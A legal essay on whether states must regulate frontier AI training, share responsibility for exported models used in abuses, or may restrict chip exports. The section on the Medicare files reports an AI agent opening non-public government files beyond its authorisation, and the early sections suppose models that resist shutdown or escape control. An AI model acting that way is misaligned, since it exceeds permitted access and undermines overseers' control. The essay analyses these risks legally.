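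The factual premise is that advanced AI may pose an extinction risk. A system might resist being shut down, or pursue a badly specified goal in a way that kills people. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could trigger a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey is evidence of concern among researchers but does not establish how likely such a catastrophe is. Druzin and colleagues accept that there is no consensus on the probability, and their argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody can rule the risk out.

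Druzin and colleagues then turn to precaution, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under its best-known version, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. They acknowledge in footnotes that the principle's legal status is disputed. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary principle, and in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only "a trend" towards making it customary law.

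The climate opinion did not fully settle this dispute. The International Court of Justice treated the prevention of harm as a duty, but listed precaution among the guiding principles for interpreting and applying other rules. Precaution therefore cannot support the argument if it has to create an obligation by itself, but it can if State A already has a duty of due diligence, because it then helps determine how much care State A must take.

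Principle 15 is about the environment, so the argument also depends on extending precaution to AI. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and argue that environmental law was always meant to protect people. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, however, concluded in 2007 that general international law restricted the principle to the environment. His view is safer, because a food safety treaty binds its parties through their agreement to its text, and that agreement is weak evidence that states accept an unwritten rule for every dangerous technology.

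Even where precaution applies, it may permit states to regulate without requiring them to. Druzin and colleagues think it can require action. They cite the word "shall" in the Rio Declaration and the link the law of the sea tribunal drew between precaution and due diligence. The international lawyer James Crawford described the principle as one that can justify regulation before the evidence is clear. Under that weaker reading, a government could cite precaution to defend its own AI rules against a trade complaint, but State B could not use it to force State A to adopt any.

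A much stronger version would make developers prove that a model is safe before they release it. Druzin and colleagues find this logical because developers hold most of the information, but they concede it lacks enough international support. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof.

The right to life gives the argument a firmer legal basis. It appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and Druzin and colleagues consider it part of customary law as well. States must not kill people arbitrarily, and they must also protect people from threats to life, including natural disasters and dangerous private businesses. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, requires due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody dies, and has endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental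 threats. Relying on this right also has a practical advantage, because existing human rights courts and committees can hear complaints.

How certain or close a threat must be is contested. The European Court of Human Rights has required a "real and immediate risk" to life in cases about police protection of particular people. Druzin and colleagues argue that this test is too narrow for threats to society at large. They cite the Committee's 2022 decision on a complaint against Australia by Torres Strait Islanders, which considered sea level rise ten to fifteen years ahead. But the majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. They also cite the European Court's case about a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, but experts had specifically warned of such an explosion. Both cases support a duty to act on distant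 or potential dangers, but those dangers were much better understood than human extinction by AI.

It is also unclear whether State A owes this duty to people in State B. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which accepted that a state can be responsible when activities in its territory cause significant damage to people abroad. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view and refused to hear a climate complaint by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries. The International Court of Justice did not decide in its climate opinion when a state's human rights duties extend abroad. State A's residents therefore have a stronger claim under this argument than State B's.

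If all these steps hold, State A must assess the danger and pass laws on the licensing, operation, security and supervision of AI development. Druzin and colleagues conclude that State A has a duty to regulate, but they leave the specific measures open. A government could meet this duty while still allowing frontier training.

### Physical harm, disagreement and reasonable care

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles cover activities that risk causing significant harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission left out harm from economic and similar policies to keep the subject manageable. Its commentary illustrates the physical link with a weapons stockpile. The articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion, which follows from the nature of the materials, but not the weapons' use in war, because storing them does not entail that use.

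Model weights on a server cannot explode as stockpiled weapons can, so the comparison depends on how the harm occurs. If a criminal used State A's model to design a pathogen, State A could compare the attack with the belligerent use of a stockpiled weapon. If the model itself broke into a power grid during testing and shut it down, the case would be closer to an accidental explosion, because the danger would come from the activity State A had licensed.

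State B can reply that the 2001 articles are not a treaty and define only their own scope, so they do not replace the broader rule in *Corfu Channel*. That rule protects other states' rights, not only the physical condition of their territory. This reply is sound on these points, but governments have been cautious about applying the rule to computer networks. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from twenty governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, listed a similar commitment as a voluntary norm. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential unofficial study of international law in cyberspace, treats the duty as binding but says it does not require general preventive measures. State B's case is therefore much stronger for deaths and destroyed equipment than for stolen data or lost jobs.

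Expert disagreement about the risk makes it harder for State B to show what care the law requires. Climate scientists agree on a large body of findings, whereas AI researchers still dispute whether AI poses an extinction threat. Some critics conclude that governments should wait. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that regulation would sacrifice certain benefits to guard against speculative harm.

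Under the International Court of Justice's opinion, plausible indications of risk are enough to require attention, and stronger evidence requires stronger measures. The disagreement therefore gives State A a reason to investigate and to choose measures that fit the evidence. Precaution also allows states to consider costs, because Principle 15 refers to cost-effective measures. Druzin and colleagues note that even Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar known for criticising the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety for catastrophic risks of unknown probability.

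State A's best defence is that due diligence requires it to take care but does not require it to abandon the activity. The tribunal let the Trail smelter keep operating, and the Uruguayan mill stayed open. This defence defeats a claim that the law forbids all frontier training, but it is available only if State A took some care. A government that licensed the project without examining it could not rely on the defence.

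### The Medicare files

An incident in June 2026 shows how difficult a claim against a state can be. An AI agent run by the American company OpenAI opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools and limited supervision. Australia could ask whether the United States had breached any duty towards it.

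Attribution is the most direct route to state responsibility, but the least promising. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs and of private parties that exercise governmental authority or act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is also responsible for private conduct that it later adopts as its own. OpenAI is a private company, and being based in the United States does not make it part of the government. The Court required a high degree of control in *Nicaragua*, where it did not attribute the rebels' conduct in general to the United States, even though the United States had financed, trained and equipped them. The agent's act was therefore not an act of the United States unless American officials had directed its work or exercised governmental powers through it.

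This holds even though the agent was software. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued in March 2026 that states remain responsible for what their AI cyber tools do, however complex the technology. A state answers for its organs even when they exceed their instructions, so if the American military had been running the agent, the United States could not have escaped responsibility by saying that the software had strayed from its task. But his argument starts from a government's decision to develop, acquire or deploy the system, and here a company made that decision.

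Australia would therefore have to base its claim on the United States' own failure to prevent the intrusion, and *Corfu Channel* requires knowledge on the part of the state for that. OpenAI's knowledge does not count as the government's. In 1949 the judges inferred Albania's knowledge from its close watch over its coast, although they said that control of territory alone does not prove knowledge. A court could not draw a similar inference about the agents that American companies run every day, so Australia would need evidence that officials had received a warning and could have acted on it. Australia might argue instead that due diligence required the United States to have a system for learning about such risks, but this applies the environmental rule to computer networks, where governments have not clearly accepted it.

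Australia has a better argument on foreseeability. For state-run systems, Marques would ask whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable when the system was deployed, and he treats predictable behaviour as foreseeable where testing, safeguards or supervision were inadequate. His example is Stuxnet, malicious software that reportedly targeted particular industrial equipment but spread further. Nobody could have predicted that an agent would open these particular Medicare files, but unauthorised access by an agent connected to the internet was a foreseeable type of accident. This would support a claim that the United States should have had rules on testing and containment, though it would not establish that better rules would have prevented the incident.

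The damage may have been too slight. *Trail Smelter* required serious consequences, and the later environmental cases require significant harm. Opening a file destroys nothing and threatens nobody's life. If the files contained many people's medical records, Australia could argue that the loss of privacy was serious, but it would be asking a court to extend a duty that developed in cases about physical damage. If they contained routine administrative documents, the claim would probably fail even if the duty covered loss of privacy.

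The incident alone does not establish a breach by the United States. Australia can investigate the company under Australian criminal law, much as Turkey prosecuted the officer of the *Lotus* for effects on a Turkish ship. Once the incident was public, American officials also had notice of the danger. If they did nothing and something similar happened again, Australia would find it easier to prove knowledge and foreseeability.

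### What State A would have to do

If the duty covers frontier models, State A has to act before it issues the licence. The Court set out the steps in a 2015 judgment on river works and a road along the border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. A state must first check whether a project risks significant harm abroad. If it does, the state must do a full assessment, and if that confirms the risk, it must notify and consult the states that may be affected where this is necessary to decide on preventive measures. Costa Rica breached the duty because it built its road without an environmental impact assessment, even though Nicaragua did not prove that the road had caused it significant harm.

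Each state decides the specific content of an assessment in light of the project's size and likely effects. A serious assessment of the training run would cover whether the model could help people attack State B, whether it could act outside its developer's control, and whether thieves could steal the weights. Druzin and colleagues point out that nobody can predict an AI system's full capabilities at the design stage, whereas an engineer can estimate a mill's discharge from its design. One assessment before the run would therefore be inadequate, and State A should require more testing during training and again before any export.

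The assessment must also cover the planned transfer to State C. The International Court of Justice said that assessments of individual projects may have to include their downstream effects. Foster reports that two of its judges, Bhandari and Cleveland, think a government must consider the burning of the fuel when deciding whether to license fossil fuel production. Similarly, to assess an export of weights, State A would have to ask who will run them and with what safeguards. Because State A cannot recall the weights, it has to exercise most of its care before the transfer. If the risk is serious, the duty would even support withholding the weights.

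It is harder to know which states to notify about a model than about a factory. Uruguay knew that Argentina was across the river, but a model on the internet could cause harm in any country. State B has at least identified itself by objecting. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention, a notified state has up to six months to reply, and the notifying state should not authorise the activity while it waits. The training run takes only 116 days, so State A would have to notify State B well before it starts. State A could withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, but would still have to cooperate in good faith.

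When State A consults State B, it must listen, consider changes and take State B's interests into account if they cannot agree, but State B has no veto. Similarly, the International Court of Justice said that the duty to cooperate on the environment does not require states to conclude treaties, but does require good faith efforts to find some form of collective action. State A could therefore refuse to join the forty-one states' treaty, though if the same duty applied to AI, it would still have to discuss the risk.

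A state's duty to supervise continues after it grants the licence. The International Court of Justice requires states to have laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, and to be vigilant enough to make them work. For State A this could mean inspections, security standards for the weights, compulsory incident reporting and a legal power to suspend the run. Wealthy and technically advanced states must do more than others, and any state that hosts a frontier developer is likely to belong to that group.

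### Whether the duty could require a halt

No court or tribunal permanently stopped the activity in any of these cases. In *Pulp Mills*, the judges rejected Argentina's request for an interim order to suspend construction by fourteen votes to one, because Argentina had not shown an imminent threat of irreparable damage. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice held that parties to the law of the sea convention do not have to end marine pollution from greenhouse gases immediately, although the standard of care is stringent.

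A temporary halt is easier to justify. If State A had skipped the assessment, it could correct the breach by pausing the run until it had done one. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles also cover a state that plans an activity without notifying a neighbour. If the two governments then consult, the first state must, if the neighbour asks, reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

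Due diligence could require a permanent halt only in extreme circumstances. It obliges a state to use all the means reasonably available to it, including refusing a licence. Suppose that tests of smaller models gave strong evidence that the full run would produce a system that its developer could not contain and that could kill large numbers of people abroad. If no safeguard reduced the danger enough, State A could hardly show that it had taken reasonable care if it still went ahead. State B would need evidence about this particular run, because a general survey of researchers would not show that every lesser measure had failed.

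State A would be the first to judge whether the evidence was that strong. Its view is not legally final, since the International Court of Justice said that the existence of a risk of significant harm should be determined objectively. But unless State A has accepted a court's jurisdiction, State B may have no judge to decide the question before the run is over.

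## Germany's arms exports and responsibility for a recipient's acts

The duty to prevent transboundary harm makes State A responsible for its own lack of care. If State C uses the exported weights to break international law, for example to plan attacks on civilians, State C is responsible for those attacks. State A does not share that responsibility merely because it supplied the model. Supplying another state is unlawful only under particular rules, most of which depend on what the supplier knew or should have known. Nicaragua has invoked several of these rules against Germany at the International Court of Justice, in a case about weapons for Israel.

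### Nicaragua's claim and the order of April 2024

Nicaragua sued Germany at the International Court of Justice on 1 March 2024, five months into the war in Gaza. It claimed that by licensing arms exports to Israel, Germany had failed to prevent genocide, helped to commit it, and breached the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on protecting people in war. Israel denies committing genocide. Nicaragua said Germany had authorised military exports to Israel worth more than €326 million in 2023, over ten times the 2022 figure. It also complained that Germany had suspended funding for the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. It asked the Court to order an immediate halt to military aid while the case was pending.

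Germany replied that it had used all reasonable means to influence Israel. It argued that the Geneva Conventions require a supplier only to assess before each export whether the recipient will use the arms unlawfully, not to stop all military support to a state at war. It added that there was no evidence that German equipment had contributed to any violation.

On 30 April 2024 the International Court of Justice, in *Nicaragua v. Germany* (2024), refused Nicaragua's request by fifteen votes to one. The court relied mostly on facts about German licensing. At least two ministries consider each application, and the government checks for a clear risk that the recipient will use the item in genocide, crimes against humanity or grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions. The value of new licences had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. Since the war began,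 Germany had granted only four licences for "war weapons", three for training ammunition or test material and one for 3,000 portable anti-tank weapons. The other 98 per cent of licences covered "other military equipment", a category that includes helmets and communications gear.

In the order, the judges found only that the circumstances "at present" did not call for emergency measures. They did not approve the exports or decide any question of jurisdiction or the merits, and they rejected Germany's request to strike out the case. Because the reasoning relies heavily on the fall in licences, it would help Germany much less if exports rose again.

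The judges also reminded all governments, not only Germany's, that they have legal duties when they supply weapons to any side in a war, since the recipient might use the weapons to violate the Genocide Convention or the Geneva Conventions. The judges thus treated the risk of misuse as a supplier's concern before anyone has proved a violation, although the reminder is not an order and creates no new duty. It mentions only arms, so State B would have to argue separately that it extends to software.

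### Where the case stands

Germany later told the Court that it had issued no licences for final export to Israel between 8 August and 12 September 2025, and that until late November it had approved only equipment unsuitable for use in Gaza. Licensing then resumed after a ceasefire. *Der Spiegel* reported approvals of nearly €800 million in the first half of 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Germany at ICJ says no arms licenses issued to Israel for weeks*. That is more than twice Nicaragua's figure for the whole of 2023, but one large contract can dominate such a total, and the total does not show what Israeli forces could use in Gaza.

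The Court heard Germany's preliminary objections in September 2026, and the hearings closed on 10 September (McIntyre, 2026, *Schrödinger's Breach*). Germany argued, among other things, that the two countries had no clear dispute when Nicaragua filed its case. Nicaragua pointed to its earlier messages to the German foreign ministry and to press statements. According to Reuters' *Nicaragua maintains German arms exports to Israel violate international law*, a ruling on jurisdiction was expected later in 2026 and a final judgment was years away. In late November the parties were still waiting for the ruling on jurisdiction.

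*The Monetary Gold Principle and Preliminary Objections* (Longobardo, 2026) examines another objection that matters for any claim about a recipient's conduct. Under the *Monetary Gold* principle, the Court will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the legal responsibility of a state that is absent and has not consented. The principle comes from a 1954 case about Albanian gold that German forces had taken from Rome. Italy wanted the gold as compensation for a wrong it said Albania had done, but Albania was not before the Court, so the judges declined to decide. Germany can argue that Nicaragua is asking the Court to rule on Israel's responsibility in Israel's absence. State A could raise the same objection if State B sued it over State C's use of the model and State C did not take part.

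### Helping another state break the law

The general rule on complicity between states is Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but the Court treated Article 16 as customary law in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), so it binds every state. A state that aids or assists another in a wrongful act is responsible if it does so "with knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act" and if the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state had committed it. The other state must commit the act. According to the Commission's commentary, the aid need not have been essential, but it must have contributed significantly.

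Article 16 applies only if the act would also be wrongful for the helper, which leaves a gap for states outside a treaty. Suppose State C joins the treaty that caps training runs at 10^26 operations, then breaks the cap with chips from State A. Even if State A knowingly helped, Article 16 does not make it responsible, because it never accepted the cap. If State C used the chips to plan a massacre, State A could not use this defence, because the ban on massacring civilians binds both states.

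Lawyers disagree about whether the helper must also intend the wrongful act. Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the commentary also requires the relevant officials to have meant to facilitate the wrongful conduct. One argument for the stricter reading is that governments constantly trade with and aid one another, and few would do so if they became responsible for every foreseeable misuse. The commentary notes that a supplier does not normally assume that risk. The argument against it is that a government that sells weapons for money or to please an ally hardly ever wants the buyer to commit crimes, so a strict test of purpose would excuse almost every supplier.

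In a 2016 paper for the London institute Chatham House, the international lawyer Harriet Moynihan proposed a middle position, that a supplier has the necessary intent if it knows, or is virtually certain, that the recipient will use its help unlawfully, whatever the supplier hopes to gain. This is the most convincing reading, because it gives the commentary some effect without making the text meaningless. The Court has not settled whether such knowledge is enough. In 2007 it said only that a state accused of complicity in genocide must at least have acted knowingly.

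### The duty to prevent genocide

*Bosnia v. Serbia* also shows that failure to prevent a crime can be much easier to prove than complicity in it. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed some 8,000 Bosniak men and boys from Srebrenica. Serbia had long given those forces money and equipment. The Court found that the killings were genocide but that Serbia was not complicit, because Bosnia had not proved that the authorities in Belgrade knew of the decision to kill when they supplied the aid. It still found that Serbia had breached the Genocide Convention's duty to prevent genocide, because Belgrade should have seen the serious risk and did nothing to use its considerable influence over the Bosnian Serbs.

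The duty to prevent genocide arises when a state knows, or should normally have known, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must use all means reasonably available to it, and how much it must do depends largely on how much it can influence the people involved. Serbia could not excuse itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed. But the Court awarded Bosnia no compensation, since nobody had shown that Serbian pressure would have averted the massacre.

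In 2007 the Court held that a state could breach the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide was committed. It abandoned that condition in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (19 November 2026), where it found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya minority. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, notes that a state can now breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. According to the law firm Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), the duty is an independent one of due diligence, and a state may not wait until the crime is complete.

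The change could help Nicaragua. N1's *Presuda ICY-a o obvezi sprječavanja genocida drastično mijenja međunarodno pravo*, a Croatian account of a *Guardian* article, cites the political scientist Daniela Huber, who thinks Germany's responsibility no longer necessarily depends on whether Israel has committed genocide. She also thinks the Court is now less likely to dismiss the case over Israel's absence. She is partly right about the claim that Germany failed to prevent genocide, but the judges would still have to find that Israel's conduct posed a serious risk of genocide, which comes close to judging that conduct. The change does not help the separate claim that Germany *assisted* genocide, because Article 16 still requires a wrongful act by Israel.

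Judge Peter Tomka found the new interpretation baffling. He warned that it could draw the Court into politics, encourage states to sue for orders against one another, and burden powerful states in particular, since they have the most influence. Claimants must also still prove a failure to prevent with a high level of certainty, in keeping with the seriousness of the charge, according to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026).

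A state can bring such a claim without being a victim. According to the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), the Court allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar in 2022, although the violence had not affected The Gambia, because every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in the others' compliance. If State C used State A's model against a minority at home, State B could sue State A under the Convention, provided both had accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

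### The duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions

Most wartime violations are not genocide. The relevant rule for these is Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which requires parties to "respect and ensure respect" for the Conventions in all circumstances. In the German case, the Court repeated that this obligation binds every party, including those that take no part in the conflict, and that it also follows from general principles of humanitarian law.

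States and the International Committee of the Red Cross disagree about how far the duty restricts suppliers. The Committee, which promotes the Conventions, believes that a state must not transfer weapons if the facts or the recipient's past conduct lead it to expect violations. In 2016, the United States government rejected a general legal duty to secure other states' compliance. Germany's position before the Court is between these two, accepting a duty to assess the risk but not to halt all support. An exporter that makes no assessment would not meet even the German standard. The Article does not mention arms, so it can cover software that helps an army choose whom to attack.

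### Treaties that restrict transfers

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, regulates arms exports directly. Article 6 forbids a party to authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Without such knowledge, the party must still assess the risks under Article 7 and refuse the export if there is an overriding risk of serious violations.

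But the treaty covers only eight categories of conventional arms, from battle tanks and combat aircraft to small arms, along with their ammunition and certain parts and components. Software is not on the list. A targeting program inside an exported missile is covered as part of the missile, but one sold separately probably is not. State B could argue that the program is a component, but the treaty covers parts only where the export makes it possible to assemble a listed weapon. A general-purpose model is clearly not covered. Parties may add items to their national lists, and the European Union's common military list includes specially designed military software. Germany and France must therefore require a license to export a targeting program even where the treaty does not cover it.

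The weapons conventions use broader language. Under Article III of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, a party may not "in any way" assist a state, a group of states or an international organisation to make or acquire biological weapons. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention forbids parties to assist "anyone", in any way, in a prohibited activity. Neither convention requires the assistance to be physical. If State A adapted a model to design pathogens and gave it to State C, knowing that State C had a secret weapons programme, State A would be assisting State C in the ordinary sense of the word.

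It is much harder to call a general-purpose model assistance just because it can answer chemistry questions. Both conventions protect peaceful scientific exchange, and Article X of the biological convention gives parties a right to the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful purposes. If any transfer of useful knowledge counted as assistance, universities would breach the conventions by teaching foreign students microbiology. The conventions do not specify what a state must know before its help becomes unlawful, but some link to a weapons effort seems necessary. Tests showing that a particular model gives step-by-step help with a nerve agent would strengthen State B's argument, especially if State A had seen the results before it approved the export.

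Security Council embargoes can bind all members of the United Nations, including those outside these treaties. Their wording varies, but many cover weapons, "related materiel" and technical assistance with military activities, and the last two categories could include a targeting program. The Council has imposed no such embargo on Israel. The Council's resolution 1540 of 2004 forbids every state to support private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which partly fills the gap left by the biological convention's narrower list of recipients.

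The main AI exporters have accepted most of these rules, but not all of them:

| Source of the limit | United States | China | France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 16, as custom | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| Genocide Convention | Party, but rejects the Court's automatic jurisdiction | Party, but rejects the Court's automatic jurisdiction | Parties, except Japan |
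| Geneva Conventions | Party | Party | Parties |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Signed in 2013, not a party | Party since 2020 | Parties |
| Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions | Party to both | Party to both | Parties to both |
| Security Council embargoes | Bound | Bound | Bound |

In 2019 the United States told the United Nations that it did not intend to join the Arms Trade Treaty, which ended any duty it had as a signatory not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Nicaragua could not have sued the United States, Israel's largest arms supplier, instead of Germany, the second largest, because of the US position on the Court's jurisdiction. A state harmed by the use of an American or Chinese model would face the same obstacle.

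### A targeting system for a state at war

Suppose State A licenses a company to sell State C, which is at war, a program that picks targets from phone records and drone footage. United Nations investigators have already published evidence that State C bombs family homes when it suspects one resident is a fighter. State A knows who the buyer is, what the program is for and how the buyer has been acting. If State C uses the program for more such attacks, the program contributes significantly to them. The attacks would also be unlawful if State A carried them out itself.

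State A could argue that it hoped the program would be used lawfully. That argument might succeed under a strict test of intent, but on Moynihan's reading it would fail if further unlawful attacks were virtually certain. The duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions gives State B a second claim that does not depend on State A's purpose. State A could lawfully sell the same program if State C had a good record and sound procedures for checking targets.

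State A's licence matters because the seller is a private company, whose knowledge does not count as the government's. If the licensing review requires the company to submit test results showing that the program often mistakes civilians for fighters, the officials who approve the sale know it too. A government that asks fewer questions to avoid such knowledge has a poor defence, because the Geneva duty and the duty to prevent genocide both require it to pay attention to risk.

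### A general model for a government

Suppose State A gives State C the weights of its 10^27-operation model for use in hospitals and tax offices. State C's security service later uses a copy to compile lists of dissidents for unlawful detention. State A knew that State C had a poor human rights record and could have guessed that the security service would be interested in the model. This is probably not enough for Article 16, which requires knowledge of the circumstances of a particular wrongful act rather than general suspicion about a government.

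What matters is what State A knew when it gave the aid, so a later discovery does not make the original transfer unlawful. But State A would take a serious legal risk if it kept sending updates or engineers after learning about the lists. With remote access, every day of service is new aid. A supplier that hosts the model may also be able to see how customers use it, and it can cut them off. State A therefore has more control than if it had transferred the weights, and more responsibility, because the duty to prevent genocide grows with a state's capacity to influence events. If a serious risk of genocide arose in State C, State A would have to consider suspending access. If it had transferred the weights instead, it would have to rely on diplomatic pressure and whatever else it still supplied.

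### Weights published for anyone

In the third case, State A allows the company to publish the weights. Article 16 concerns help to another state, but most of the millions of people who can download the weights are private users whose acts are not the acts of any state. If a government is among the users, State A has not chosen it as a recipient and may never learn that it has a copy. State A can predict that somebody will misuse the model, but it does not know who will do it, against whom or how. If State A has no licensing rule and the company publishes the weights, it is doubtful that the state has given any aid.

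In the 1986 *Nicaragua* case, the Court found that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law by producing a manual on guerrilla warfare and distributing it to the rebels. The manual included advice on "neutralizing" selected officials such as judges. The Court considered whether violations were likely or foreseeable, and noted that the United States knew of allegations about the rebels' conduct. Supplying information can therefore make a state responsible, but the United States produced this manual for a particular armed group and gave it to that group, whereas a general-purpose model that anyone can download is closer to a chemistry textbook.

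State A could not avoid responsibility by disguising a delivery as a publication of the weights. If it had refused State C the model because of an embargo, then told State C's army when and where the files would appear, a court could treat the publication as a transfer to State C. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids assistance to "anyone", might also apply if State A approved the release despite tests showing that the model gave detailed, usable help with nerve agents. State B would still have to persuade a court that a public release assists a prohibited activity even when State A knows of no one planning it.

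Publishing the model thus reaches the most recipients, including governments that State A could not lawfully supply directly, and gives State A the least risk of being responsible for complicity. State B would do better to base its objection on the duty to prevent transboundary harm, because that duty does not depend on State A knowing who will misuse the model.

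## United States chip controls and China's complaint at the WTO

State C could have the opposite grievance from State B's. It may want to train frontier models itself, but another government refuses to sell it the chips. China has been in this position since October 2022, when the United States began to restrict its access to advanced chips. China has complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main trade treaties. Both countries are members and have accepted those treaties' rules on exports, so a government that has signed no AI treaty may still have given up some of its freedom to withhold chips.

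### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, issued the first rule in October 2022. The rule required licences for advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment going to China, and limited how Americans could help make advanced chips there. BIS applied a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse a licence.

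In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set export terms worldwide. As Kumar describes it on Völkerrechtsblog, the United States and eighteen close allies could obtain controlled chips without a licence, while twenty-three countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, faced a presumption of denial. Every other country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027 before further licensing applied. It could double that quota by agreeing to align its export controls with American standards. If State A were in this middle group, the 100,000 chips for its training run would use up the doubled quota. The rule would also have controlled the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, a kind of restriction Washington returned to in June 2026.

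Companies never had to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, two days before the main deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. BIS did not remove the rule from its regulations until November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), though many accounts, including Kumar's, date the rescission to May 2025.

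American policy towards China had meanwhile loosened. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. The conditions included testing in the United States, checks on buyers, a 25 per cent tariff on chips passing through the country on their way to China, and a cap on shipments of half the quantity sold to American customers. More powerful chips stayed under the presumption of denial.

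Few of these chips may now be reaching China, although Washington allows the sales. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but it announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Beijing restricts imports of the H200 because it wants Chinese companies to use domestic processors, and about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. China's shortage of H200s is therefore partly its own government's choice, which would make it harder to calculate what the American controls have cost the country.

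In the same week BIS tightened its rules on renting chips. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often still pay to use them in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At the speed assumed for State A's chips, 760 would take about 42 years to complete a run of 10^27 operations. The rule therefore covers many customers with far too little computing power to train a frontier model.

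### China's complaint

China filed its complaint, known as DS615, on 12 December 2022. Its main claims were under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO treaty on trade in goods. China argued that the American controls restrict exports unlawfully and treat it worse than other members, and that security was a pretext for preserving an American lead in technology. It also made claims under the treaties on services, investment and patents.

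A WTO case begins with consultations between the two governments. The United States agreed to talk, but said in its January 2023 reply that national security is a political matter that WTO dispute settlement cannot review or resolve. It let Taiwan join the consultations and refused Russia. If consultations have not settled a dispute within sixty days, the complaining government may request a panel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the WTO and U.S. Trade Agreements*. A panel is usually three trade experts who act as judges. China could have requested one from February 2023, but it has only revised and extended its complaint, most recently in January 2025. The U.S. Trade Representative's case page, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists the dispute as pending and records no panel.

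No WTO judge has assessed the chip controls. The fullest public analysis, Jaffe's *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (2026), uses the treaty's history and case law to predict how a panel would rule. Jaffe finds that governments have very rarely challenged each other's security export controls, and that no panel has ruled on the merits of such a challenge.

### The ban on export restrictions

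Under GATT Article XI, a member may not prohibit or restrict exports to another member, whether through quotas, "export licences or other measures". It may tax exports, because the ban excludes duties and other charges. Requiring a licence that the government usually refuses seems an obvious breach.

Jaffe sets out the American reply that the drafters meant licences for allocating quotas, not licences for controlling sensitive technology. He finds some support for this in a case that the United States, the European Union and Japan brought against China over rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. In 2014 they defeated China's export quotas under Article XI, but they did not use that article against separate conditions on which companies could export, such as minimum capital. This support is weak, because litigants do not concede an argument by omitting it, and the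 complainants could instead challenge those conditions under the commitments China made when it joined the WTO.

The case law on licensing mostly favours China. In 1988 a GATT panel found that delays of up to three months in issuing Japanese export licences for semiconductors amounted to a restriction. In 1999 a panel in a case against India held that any import licence that officials may refuse at their discretion is a restriction, because some goods may not get one. Article XI uses the same words for imports and exports. In 2012 the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods told members to notify all their quantitative restrictions and give a legal justification for each, and the WTO's guide lists the security exception as a possible justification. This suggests that Article XI covers security controls, since governments would not otherwise need to justify them.

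The structure of the treaty supports the same reading. The security exception expressly protects measures on the arms trade, and governments control arms exports mainly through licences. If those licences were never restrictions, the clause would be largely unnecessary. China therefore has the better case under Article XI, although Jaffe gives more weight to the lack of direct precedent and regards the point as open.

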